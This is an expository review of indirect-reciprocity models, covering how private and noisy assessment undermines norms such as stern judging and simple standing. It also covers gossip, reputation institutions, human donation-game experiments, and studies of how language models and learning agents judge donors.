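In the models so far, everyone in a community shares one opinion of each player. Under private assessment, observers keep their own opinions and may disagree. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022) gives three reasons: some observers miss an act, some misjudge it, and some apply a different norm.

Suppose everybody thinks well of everybody else, except that Carol misjudged Ben's last act and thinks he is bad. Ann now helps Ben. Under stern judging, everyone approves except Carol, who believes Ann helped a bad recipient. By the next period Ben has acted again and Carol may have changed her mind about him, but now she is wrong about Ann. She will then misjudge whoever helps Ann, and the error will keep passing from one person to the next. Under simple standing and image scoring, Carol approves of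 Ann's help like everyone else, and the disagreement ends there.

If Carol is Ben's next donor, she refuses him. The others see her refuse a recipient they consider good, which makes her bad in their eyes under all three norms. Under simple standing and stern judging, the others approve if the next donor refuses her. Under image scoring, her refusal starts one of the chains of bad reputations described earlier.

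The table shows the long-run result when everyone follows the norm and sees every act, but each observer independently misjudges 1% of acts.

| Norm | Two observers agree about a player | Help, private opinions | Help, shared opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 99% |

Private opinions don't make image scoring worse, because its verdicts never depend on what observers think of the recipient. Simple standing loses about one percentage point, and stern judging loses its entire advantage over image scoring.

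### Why stern judging collapses

The collapse follows from a short calculation. A good reputation and an act of help each count as +1, and a bad reputation and a refusal each count as −1. Under stern judging, an observer's verdict on the donor is the donor's act multiplied by the observer's view of the recipient. Helping the good gives (+1)(+1) = +1, refusing the bad gives (−1)(−1) = +1, and the other two cases give −1. An error reverses the sign, so the verdict is also multiplied by e, which is −1 if the observer makes a mistake and +1 otherwise.

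When Carol and Dan both watch Ann meet Ben, their verdicts on her are

Carol: act × (Carol's view of Ben) × e₁

Dan: act × (Dan's view of Ben) × e₂

The product of the two verdicts is +1 if they agree about Ann and −1 if they disagree. The act appears twice in this product, and since its square is always 1, it cancels:

(Carol's view of Ben) × (Dan's view of Ben) × e₁e₂.

Carol and Dan therefore agree about Ann only as far as they already agreed about Ben. Let C be the average of such products over all pairs of observers, which measures how strongly their opinions are correlated. Each e averages 1 − 2μ, and the errors are independent, so after every round of judgements

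C′ = (1 − 2μ)²C.

If everyone agrees at the start, C after t rounds is (1 − 2μ)^(2t). With μ = 0.01, C falls to about 0.13 after 50 rounds. Two observers then agree 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

As agreement declines, donors help less often. An observer who makes no mistake approves of Ann exactly when he shares her view of the recipient, so the share of good opinions also tends to one half. After 50 rounds, donors help in 57% of meetings.

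Ann loses her reason to help even sooner. When she meets someone she considers good, observers who agree with her will reward help, and those who disagree will punish it. If a fraction h of them agree, helping pays only when

δ(1 − 2μ)(2h − 1)b ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, helping is worthwhile for a donor only if at least 69% of observers share her view of the recipient. After 36 rounds, too few of them do. Players who foresaw this would not help in the round before either, because helping could bring them no reward. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they would not help even in the first.

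In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved that under stern judging the share of good opinions falls to exactly one half in a very large population. If help sometimes fails, missed observations are enough to cause this fall, even when nobody misjudges an act. In one simulation, 100 players each saw 99% of acts and misjudged 1% of them. After 50 games, nearly everyone still agreed about each player. After 5,000 games, or about 50 acts per player, no pattern remained in their opinions.

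Without new errors, disagreement under stern judging can also divide a population into two lasting, hostile camps. Members of each camp think well only of their own side, so they help one another and refuse to help anyone in the other camp. Ann thinks badly of an outsider who refuses to help her friend and well of one who refuses to help her enemy, so nobody has a reason to change sides.

*Judging*, the strictest of the leading eight, splits a community into many such groups, according to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025). The paper notes that similar divisions are common in real social networks, so judging may have some advantage even though it leads people to help each other so little.

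### How the leading eight fare

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all of the leading eight norms in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). For each norm, they simulated 30 followers with 30 unconditional helpers and 30 defectors. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an act and a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. The first two columns of figures show what followers thought of one another and of the defectors.

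The last column comes from a second set of simulations. Each population had 50 players, who could follow one of the norms, help everyone or help nobody, with b = 5 and c = 1. Players tended to copy those who earned more, and new strategies rarely appeared.

| Norm | Followers considered good | Defectors considered good | Average share of players following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
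| L2, consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | 90% | 31% | under 1% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | under 1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | under 1% |
| L6, stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Followers think well of one another under L1, L3, L4 and L7, the norms that let a good donor help a bad recipient without losing her good reputation. Lee and colleagues likewise found that whether such a donor keeps her reputation determines how fast a community recovers from a single disagreement. The other four norms, under which she loses it, did best in the simulations by Santos and colleagues, where everybody shared one opinion.

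Simple standing fails in the second test for another reason. A defector can become good by refusing another defector, so once defectors are common, followers can't tell whom to refuse. Judging survives only because its followers consider everybody bad and behave exactly like defectors.

Consistent standing was the only norm that competed successfully with both rivals, but it rarely produced help in more than 65% of meetings. Hilbe and colleagues also found that when b was between about 1.5 and 5, it could be invaded by players who followed the same norm but condemned good donors for refusing to help bad recipients.

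### When simple standing is stable

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, reached a more favourable result for simple standing. They asked whether an established norm can keep out rare newcomers, while Hilbe and colleagues measured how often a norm prevails when chance can carry a small population from one strategy to another. A norm that is hard to displace may still rarely prevail if it is also hard to establish.

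Fujimoto and Ohtsuki considered a large population in which everyone sees every act. They compared all 16 second-order assessment rules and found that only three can ever be stable: simple standing, shunning, and considering everybody bad. Only simple standing produces much help. When observers misjudge 1% of acts, its followers fall into three main groups:

- About 98% of players have a good reputation with 99% of the others.
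- About 1% have just refused someone whom hardly anyone else thought bad, and nearly everybody condemns them.
- About 1% have just refused someone with a generally bad reputation, and 97% of the others approve.

Nearly everyone thinks badly of someone who never helps, so defectors can't invade. Under stern judging, by contrast, half the population thinks well of a defector, the same share that thinks well of someone who follows the norm.

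Players who consider everyone good can still invade simple standing if b is large enough. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, b must exceed about 26c when the error rate is 1%. But these players make the same errors as everyone else, so they sometimes refuse to help someone with a good reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) considered players who always help, and found that they can invade once b exceeds only about 2c.

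The lower limit has a simple explanation. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is bad. Either she misjudged him herself, or he really did refuse someone with a good reputation. When errors are rare, these two cases are about equally likely, so about half of the observers will think he is good and condemn her for refusing him. Helping him therefore has an expected value of δb/2, and she prefers to help if this is greater than c. Simple standing is then an equilibrium only if

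c/b ≤ δ ≤ 2c/b,

apart from small corrections for errors. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must lie between about 0.34 and 0.67. At δ = 0.9, Ann gains about 0.35 by helping Ben even though she thinks he is bad. Patient players again have too much reason to protect their reputations, as they do under image scoring.

Cooperation can survive this. As unconditional helpers spread, a bad reputation does less harm, because they help its holder anyway. At δ = 0.9, unconditional and conditional helpers earn the same when about 41% of players help everyone. A good reputation then still has a present value of about 1.6, so conditional helpers keep helping those they consider good, and defectors earn less than either type. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) reports such a stable mixture in simulations. Murase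 and Hilbe caution that nobody knows whether the mixture can resist a wider range of strategies, such as helping at random.

They also prove that no cooperative norm is stable if opinions are completely independent, which happens when only one person sees each act. Ann then can't infer from her own view of Ben what an observer thinks of him. Every norm therefore has the same weakness as image scoring, and Ann does best by helping everybody or nobody.

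More recent simulations confirm that the ranking of norms depends heavily on shared opinions. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, modelled 100 players who could help everyone, nobody, or only those with good reputations. With shared opinions, 1% errors and b = 5c, the rate of help was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing and 51% under image scoring. With private opinions, a norm close to image scoring still led to a moderate amount of help, but one close to stern judging led to almost none, because players could switch to defecting.

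### Gossip

People can reduce disagreement by talking to one another. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe fit into their own framework, each player first judges every other player by one randomly chosen act. Then randomly chosen pairs talk, and one person adopts the other's opinion of a third. If h is the share of good opinions, gossip lowers the chance that a second person thinks badly of someone the first considers good from 1 − h to

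(1 − h)e^(−τ),

where τ measures the amount of gossip. The table uses their equations with 1% errors. In a population of N, people replace each of their opinions about τN/2 times per round.

| Gossip, τ | Replacements per opinion, 100 people | Help, simple standing | Help, stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.19 | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 | 50 | 98% | 97% |
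| Unlimited | – | 99% | 99% |

If everyone follows the norm, simple standing gives at least as much help as stern judging at every level of gossip, but stern judging needs less gossip to be stable. With b = 3, c = 1 and no discounting, followers of stern judging have no reason to deviate once τ exceeds 0.19. Followers of simple standing gain by helping people they consider bad until τ exceeds 1.06. Simple standing is still the better norm when people gossip little, even though unconditional helpers will join its followers. Stern judging is better only when people gossip so much that it loses almost no help.

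One-to-one gossip becomes less practical as a community grows. To reach τ = 0.19, members must replace each opinion about 10 times per round in a group of 100 and about 95 times in a group of 1,000. Murase and Hilbe suggest this difficulty may limit the size of groups that can cooperate through reputation. Telling many people at once avoids much of the problem. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, argues that public gossip works well because it reaches more people and helps them coordinate.

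Gossip makes opinions more alike but not more accurate. A mistake that everybody shares does little harm, since the person misjudged can recover after missing one act of help. Uchida and Sasaki point out that false rumours that reach only some people are worse, because they create the disagreements that gossip is supposed to remove.

### An institution that announces reputations

A court, a guild or a rating website can announce a single verdict on each player. If everyone accepts these verdicts, opinions are shared again, and stern judging regains the largest margin against deviators. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin study why people would accept such verdicts in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021).

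Suppose that everybody uses stern judging, but only a share a of the population accepts the institution's verdicts, while the others rely on their own opinions, which soon become random. A player who accepts the verdicts keeps a good reputation with the institution and receives help from everyone else who accepts them. The institution judges a player who relies on her own opinions to be good only half the time. Leaving errors aside, accepting the verdicts raises a player's payoff by a(b − c)/2 per period, so a player gains by accepting them as soon as anyone else does.

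Only people who accept the verdicts will reliably reward Ann for following them, so helping is worthwhile for her only if δ(1 − 2μ)ab ≥ c. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and an error rate of 1%, their share, a, must be at least 38%. Below that, she does better by refusing everybody.

The institution also has to observe people's conduct and judge it honestly. Its occasional random mistakes do no more harm than mistakes do when everyone shares the same opinion of each person. But if its officials take bribes or favour their friends, everyone who trusts them will punish the wrong people.

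### Judging from the donor's point of view

Carol could also judge Ann by what Ann believed about Ben. If Ann thought Ben was good and helped him, Carol approves, even if Carol herself thinks he is bad. If observers judge this way under stern judging, a donor who follows the norm looks good to every observer who makes no mistake.

Observers need not do this every time. Suppose they take the donor's point of view in a fraction E of their judgements. Two observers who both do so agree about a follower unless one of them makes a mistake, which adds new agreement in every round. The correlation then settles at

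C = E²(1 − 2μ)²/[1 − (1 − 2μ)²(1 − E²)]

instead of falling to zero. With 1% errors, donors help in 64% of meetings if E is 10%, 84% if it is 25%, 96% if it is 50%, and 99% if observers always take the donor's view. Simple standing already reaches 98% without any of this, so stern judging is the better norm only when observers take the donor's point of view most of the time. In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (2019), Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin also found that the norms that do best under shared opinions need a high degree of such empathy.

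When Ann refuses to help Ben, an observer, Carol, has difficulty finding out what Ann believed about him. If Carol takes Ann's word for it, a defector can always claim that the recipient seemed bad. If Carol infers Ann's opinion from the refusal itself, every refusal looks justified. Perspective-taking works only if observers have independent evidence of the donor's opinion, such as what Ann said about Ben before she met him.

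Forgiving people at random is much easier but doesn't solve the problem. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests two versions with the leading eight norms. In the first, observers sometimes give a good reputation to a donor they would normally consider bad. Since each observer forgives different people, this creates new disagreements, and cooperation falls under every norm that had sustained any. In the second, donors sometimes help recipients they consider bad. Everybody can see this help, so it creates less disagreement, but it also benefits defectors. Cooperation rises only under the staying norm, and is highest when donors forgive about 8% of the time. Even then, fewer than 30% of players follow the norm on average.

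### Finer scores

With only two reputations, one misjudged act can make a good player look bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, let each observer keep a score from −5 to +5 for every other player. An approved act raises the score by one, and a disapproved act lowers it by one. The observer treats the player as good if the score is at least 0 and as bad otherwise.

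If an observer misjudges 5% of a follower's acts, the follower's score is nearly always close to +5. The chance that it is below 0 is less than one in a million, compared with a one in 20 chance of a bad reputation when reputation depends on a single act. Observers therefore nearly always agree that the follower is good, and a mistaken view rarely affects their next judgement. In the simulations, followers of all eight norms, including stern judging, came to think well of one another.

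Finer scores were not enough to make all eight norms succeed against defectors. Four reached high rates of cooperation: standing, consistent standing, staying and judging. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues conclude that a successful norm must not make it too easy for bad players to become good. Two simpler norms, simple standing and stern judging, make it too easy because they let a bad player recover by refusing to help another bad player, which the four successful norms don't allow.

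Scores also weaken the incentive to help, because players with a high score can refuse a few times and still be seen as good, as under image scoring. Evolutionary simulations that include only followers, unconditional helpers and defectors can't measure the harm such players would do. Lee and colleagues found a similar drawback in reputations that vary continuously, because the less an opinion responds to each new act, the larger b must be relative to c to keep cooperation stable.

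### Choosing what to ignore

Observers can also avoid disagreement by not judging every act they see, but it matters which acts they ignore. If observers each skip acts at random, they base their opinions on different evidence, and stern judging collapses as it does when they miss acts by accident.

Under the staying norm, observers who consider a recipient bad don't change their opinion of the donor. Suppose Ann, whom everyone considers good, helps Ben, whom only Carol considers bad. Carol keeps her good opinion of Ann and the others approve of the help, so they still agree about Ann. Simple standing also preserves this agreement, because observers approve of any act towards a bad recipient. However, this lets defectors gain a good reputation when they meet a bad recipient, whereas under staying they remain bad.

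Staying is therefore the best of these norms for observers who rate others only as good or bad and can't share their opinions. But when information is noisy, unconditional helpers do slightly better than staying's followers. These helpers can spread until defectors invade, which kept staying's share of the population low in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

Schmid and colleagues found that when reports about others are very unreliable, players may do best to ignore them all and rely on their own experience. This works only for people who meet the same partners again.

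## Which rules people and language models apply

Simple standing and stern judging both depend on observers who excuse a justified refusal. If observers instead think worse of anyone who refuses to help, the community ends up with image scoring and its chains of bad reputations. Researchers have studied whether people excuse justified refusals by having them play the donation game for money, though many of these experiments can't show which norm people apply.

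### What an experiment has to separate

Suppose Carol is deciding whether to help Ann. People who often refuse to help tend to be bad under all three norms, so if Carol favours people who often help, she could be following any of them. To tell the norms apart, Carol must also know whether the people Ann helped or refused were good or bad. If Carol favours a donor who refused a bad recipient over one who refused a good recipient, she excuses justified refusals, so she isn't following image scoring. If she also favours a donor who helped a good recipient over one who helped a bad recipient, she is following stern judging rather than simple standing.

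Carol's choices also don't always reflect her opinions. She may think well of Ann but refuse to help so she can save money, or think badly of Ann but help because it improves her own score.

### People reward helpers

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested whether people prefer to help those who have helped others. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020), a replication, reports that 79 people played in the original experiment, in groups of about ten, and that each had six chances to give money. Players knew one another only by number, and a public display showed their image scores. Recipients who got money had significantly higher scores than those whom donors refused.

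The replication had 60 participants in six groups of ten, who played 12 rounds. Giving cost the donor £0.50 and earned the recipient £2. Donors saw how often the recipient had given in his last five turns as donor. Donors gave about 70% of the time. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above their group's average, and those who didn't were 0.46 points below it. Eight people always gave and three never did, and in a second analysis the score had a significant effect only without these 11 players.

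Donors in the two experiments were not told whether a recipient's past refusals were justified, so the results fit standing and stern judging as well as image scoring, despite the papers' titles.

To study why donors respond to scores, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) hid some donors' scores from everyone else, so that these donors had nothing to gain from helping. *Three essays on indirect reciprocity* (Marietta Leina, 2024) reports that these donors still helped a good deal and favoured recipients with higher scores. Donors with public scores helped more. About half of their help came from concern for their own reputation and half from a wish to reward others.

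### Do people excuse justified refusals?

*Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment designed to separate image scoring from standing. Twenty-three groups of seven people played 16 rounds under code names. Donors could see what a recipient had done and whether the people he had met had themselves helped others. Some players always refused to help, which gave the rest many occasions for a justified refusal.

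The results differed strongly from what standing predicts and largely agreed with image scoring. People who had refused one of the constant refusers gave more to others afterwards. Under standing, such a refusal would not have harmed their reputation, so they would have had nothing to make up for. They may have given more because they expected the refusal to count against them, but they may also have wanted to give a certain amount overall and still had some left to give.

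Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), by contrast, found some support for standing in donors' choices in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*. In one version of their game, donors learned only whether the recipient had helped in his last turn as donor. In another, they also learned what the recipient's partner in that turn had done before. The extra information helped sustain cooperation.

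Even this information isn't always enough to apply a standing norm. If Ann refused Ben after he had refused someone else, her refusal is justified only if his was unjustified, and Carol would have to look further back to check that.

Researchers can also learn what people care about by letting them choose what to look up. Swakman and colleagues (2016) showed donors a recipient's last three decisions and let them ask, either for free or for a fee, how the people this recipient had helped or refused had behaved. According to Marietta Leina, donors often wanted this information, especially when the recipient had sometimes helped and sometimes refused.

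Someone who judges by image score has no use for information about the reputations of past recipients, so requests for it count against the view that people look only at whether others helped. The requests are also weak evidence against stern judging. Under that norm, donors have reason to check even a perfect record of helping, because some of the help may have gone to bad recipients.

However, people who want to know why someone refused to help may still not excuse the refusal. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour mostly fits the principles behind the leading eight, but that the evidence is mixed on whether people accept punishment that those principles justify. People may also ignore some kinds of information about a recipient, as participants did in an experiment by Okada and colleagues described in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*.

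### When a computer keeps track of standing

Milinski and colleagues suggested that the standing strategy might demand too much working memory. Marietta Leina objects that donors need to know only a recipient's current standing, not a long history. Someone still has to update that standing after every act, and in her experiment a computer did so.

In the experiment, 144 students played in groups of six. Helping gave the recipient £10 and lowered the donor's payoff by £4. Half of the students saw image scores from 0 to 5, which counted how often a player had helped in the last five turns as donor. The others saw standing scores of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The computer assigned these using the first of the leading eight norms, under which a bad donor can recover by helping anybody. Everyone started with the top score.

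| | Image score | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Average help | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Help to recipients with the top score | 79.1% | 59.2% |
| Help to recipients with a score of 0 | 58.5% | 11.5% |

People used standing much more than image scores to decide whom to help, but they helped less overall. The donors' own standing explains much of the difference:

| Donor's standing | Helps a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient |
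|---|---|---|
| Good | 82% | 12% |
| Bad | 21% | 11% |

Donors in good standing mostly followed the norm. Those in bad standing should have helped everybody, since helping once would have restored their reputation, but they rarely did. At any time, about 39% of donors were in bad standing. Some of them probably never wanted to help anyone.

They also had little to gain. Good standing raised a player's chance of getting help by 48 percentage points, worth £4.77 per turn as recipient, while helping reduced a donor's payoff by £4. In a second game, good standing was worth about £5.21 per turn as recipient, and helping reduced the payoff by £2 for half of the players and by £6 for the other half. When both players were in good standing, donors who stood to lose £2 helped 91% of the time, and those who stood to lose £6 helped 54% of the time. Players therefore helped more often when it was in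 their financial interest, though many still helped when it wasn't.

By the rates in the first table, a player who always helped under image scoring would have gained only £2.06 more per turn as recipient than one who never helped, while giving up £4 per turn as donor. The estimate is rough because few players had very low scores, but it suggests that the high rate of help was due more to goodwill, or to mistaken beliefs about what a good score was worth, than to the incentives in the theory.

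This experiment makes the memory explanation more plausible, since people relied heavily on standing once a computer worked it out for them. It doesn't show that they would excuse justified refusals themselves, because they saw only a 1 or a 0 and the computer had already decided which refusals were justified. The computer also counted help to a bad recipient as good, so the results can't show whether people would condemn such help.

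The two kinds of score also differ in their number of levels, and people may find a yes-or-no label easier to use. In a later experiment, Marietta Leina therefore compared a two-level image score with the staying norm, a stricter form of standing under which a bad donor can recover only by helping a good recipient. She found that the staying norm sustained reciprocal help best.

### Patience and longer punishments

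These experiments provide little evidence about how patient people must be. The replication had 12 rounds, and Milinski and colleagues used 16. If players know which round is last, selfish players will refuse to help in that round, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. People help anyway, so the theory of patient, selfish players can't fully explain what they do.

In Marietta Leina's experiment, the game lasted at least 40 rounds and then continued each time with a probability of two thirds. With random roles, b = 10 and c = 4, help requires a discount factor of at least 0.57. The experiment did not test this threshold, because she used the same continuation rule in every session and analysed rounds 10 to 35, when players could be certain that the game would go on. A test could compare groups whose chance of another round was, say, 0.4 or 0.8 from the start.

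The scores in these experiments also differ from reputation resets with several levels. An image score falls by at most one point after a refusal, and standing has only two levels. Penance requires people to help for several rounds in a row before they receive any help, and no participant had to do this. If only 21% of donors in bad standing help a good recipient when one act is enough to restore their reputation, a penance of three rounds would probably leave many people permanently at the lowest level. Exclusion might work better because it doesn't require people with bad reputations to help, and an experiment could compare the two.

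### How language models judge donors

Pires and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to judge each kind of act separately, using 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who helped or refused someone. In each prompt, they told the model whether it had previously thought the recipient was good or bad, and asked for its opinion of the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". The prompts combined five wordings of the story with 16 names, typical of men and women from four regions, and various situations, such as someone asking for money to buy food.

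Nearly all the models rated donors good for helping a good recipient and usually rated them bad for refusing one. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which rated donors good 85% of the time when they refused a good recipient. The models' ratings differed much more when the recipient was bad. The table shows how often five of the models rated the donor good.

| Model | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient | Closest norm |
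|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 25% | 97% | 73% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |

Fifteen of the 21 models approved of helping a recipient with a bad reputation at least 95% of the time. Only ten usually approved of refusing to help such a recipient, though every model except Llama 2 7B judged this less harshly than refusing to help a good one. Most models therefore fell between image scoring and simple standing, and in most model families the newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may judge differently.

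Pires and colleagues' paper contains a misprint in its definition of stern judging. They describe each norm by four numbers: the chances of a good verdict for helping a good recipient, refusing a good one, helping a bad one and refusing a bad one. They print (1, 0, 0, 0) for both shunning and stern judging. But in words they define stern judging as treating refusal of a bad recipient as good, so its code should be (1, 0, 0, 1). The error doesn't seem to affect the simulations, in which shunning produced help in only about 24% of meetings, far less than under stern judging.

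In these simulations, all players ask the same model for its verdict and accept it. When players share one opinion, most of the models' norms lead to help in 50% to 75% of meetings, and only Llama 3.3 70B's norm comes close to the maximum. Like stern judging, that norm loses its advantage when opinions are private. GPT-4o does worse than other models whose norms are near simple standing because it rates as good one in five donors who refuse to help a good recipient, so defectors can keep good reputations.

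The models' approval rates varied widely between prompts. Changing the names altered them by up to almost 10 percentage points, and changing the situation had a larger effect. When a prompt named a specific kind of help and explained what the donor would give up and the recipient would gain, approval for refusing a bad recipient was almost 40 points lower than in vaguer prompts. These detailed prompts are the closest to the donation game, so the overall averages may make the models look more willing to excuse justified refusals than they are in the game.

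Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a one-word verdict, especially on donors who had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left these answers out, so these two models' approval rates for donors who refused cover only the cases where the models gave a verdict.

Pires and colleagues also tried to change the verdicts of four models by adding an instruction. When they told the models that the goal was to maximize cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing to help one fell from 70% to 44%. In the simulations with shared opinions, image scoring produces less help than simple standing or stern judging, so this instruction could reduce cooperation. In another instruction, they asked the models to consider what would happen if everyone judged as they did. Llama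 3.1 8B then condemned nearly everybody, and its approval of people who helped a good recipient fell from 85% to 2%.

### Agents that learn from their own payoffs

Simpler programs can learn how to respond to reputations by trial and error. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated ten agents playing the two-way donation game under stern judging. Each agent kept estimates of its gain from helping or refusing good and bad partners. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate, but chose at random one time in ten.

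With b = 5c and a discount factor of 0.99, following stern judging is an equilibrium by a wide margin, but the agents cooperated hardly more than when reputations carried no information. Even with b = 10c, they reached only about 40% of the possible gains. Refusing to help anyone is also an equilibrium, and agents that start out behaving erratically tend to end up refusing. The theoretical results on stability show that learners can sustain cooperation once they reach it, but don't show that they will reach it.

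The design may have made learning harder. According to Anastassacos and colleagues, the agents considered their partner's reputation when learning, but not their own, so they had no direct way to connect the help they received in one round with what they had done in the round before.

The agents did much better when two of the ten were programmed always to help good partners and refuse bad ones. The other eight then learned to do the same. Anastassacos and colleagues also tried rewarding agents partly for how well their strategy would do against itself. The labels "good" and "bad" had no meaning until the agents agreed on one, and some agents helped partners labelled "good" while others helped those labelled "bad", so this reward raised cooperation to at most 75%.

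In a final version, the agents also had to learn how to judge. A randomly chosen agent judged each meeting and gained nothing directly from its verdict. Cooperation reached 80% only when half of the agents were programmed to discriminate and the rest received the extra reward. In 75% of cases, the agents then settled on image scoring instead of stern judging.
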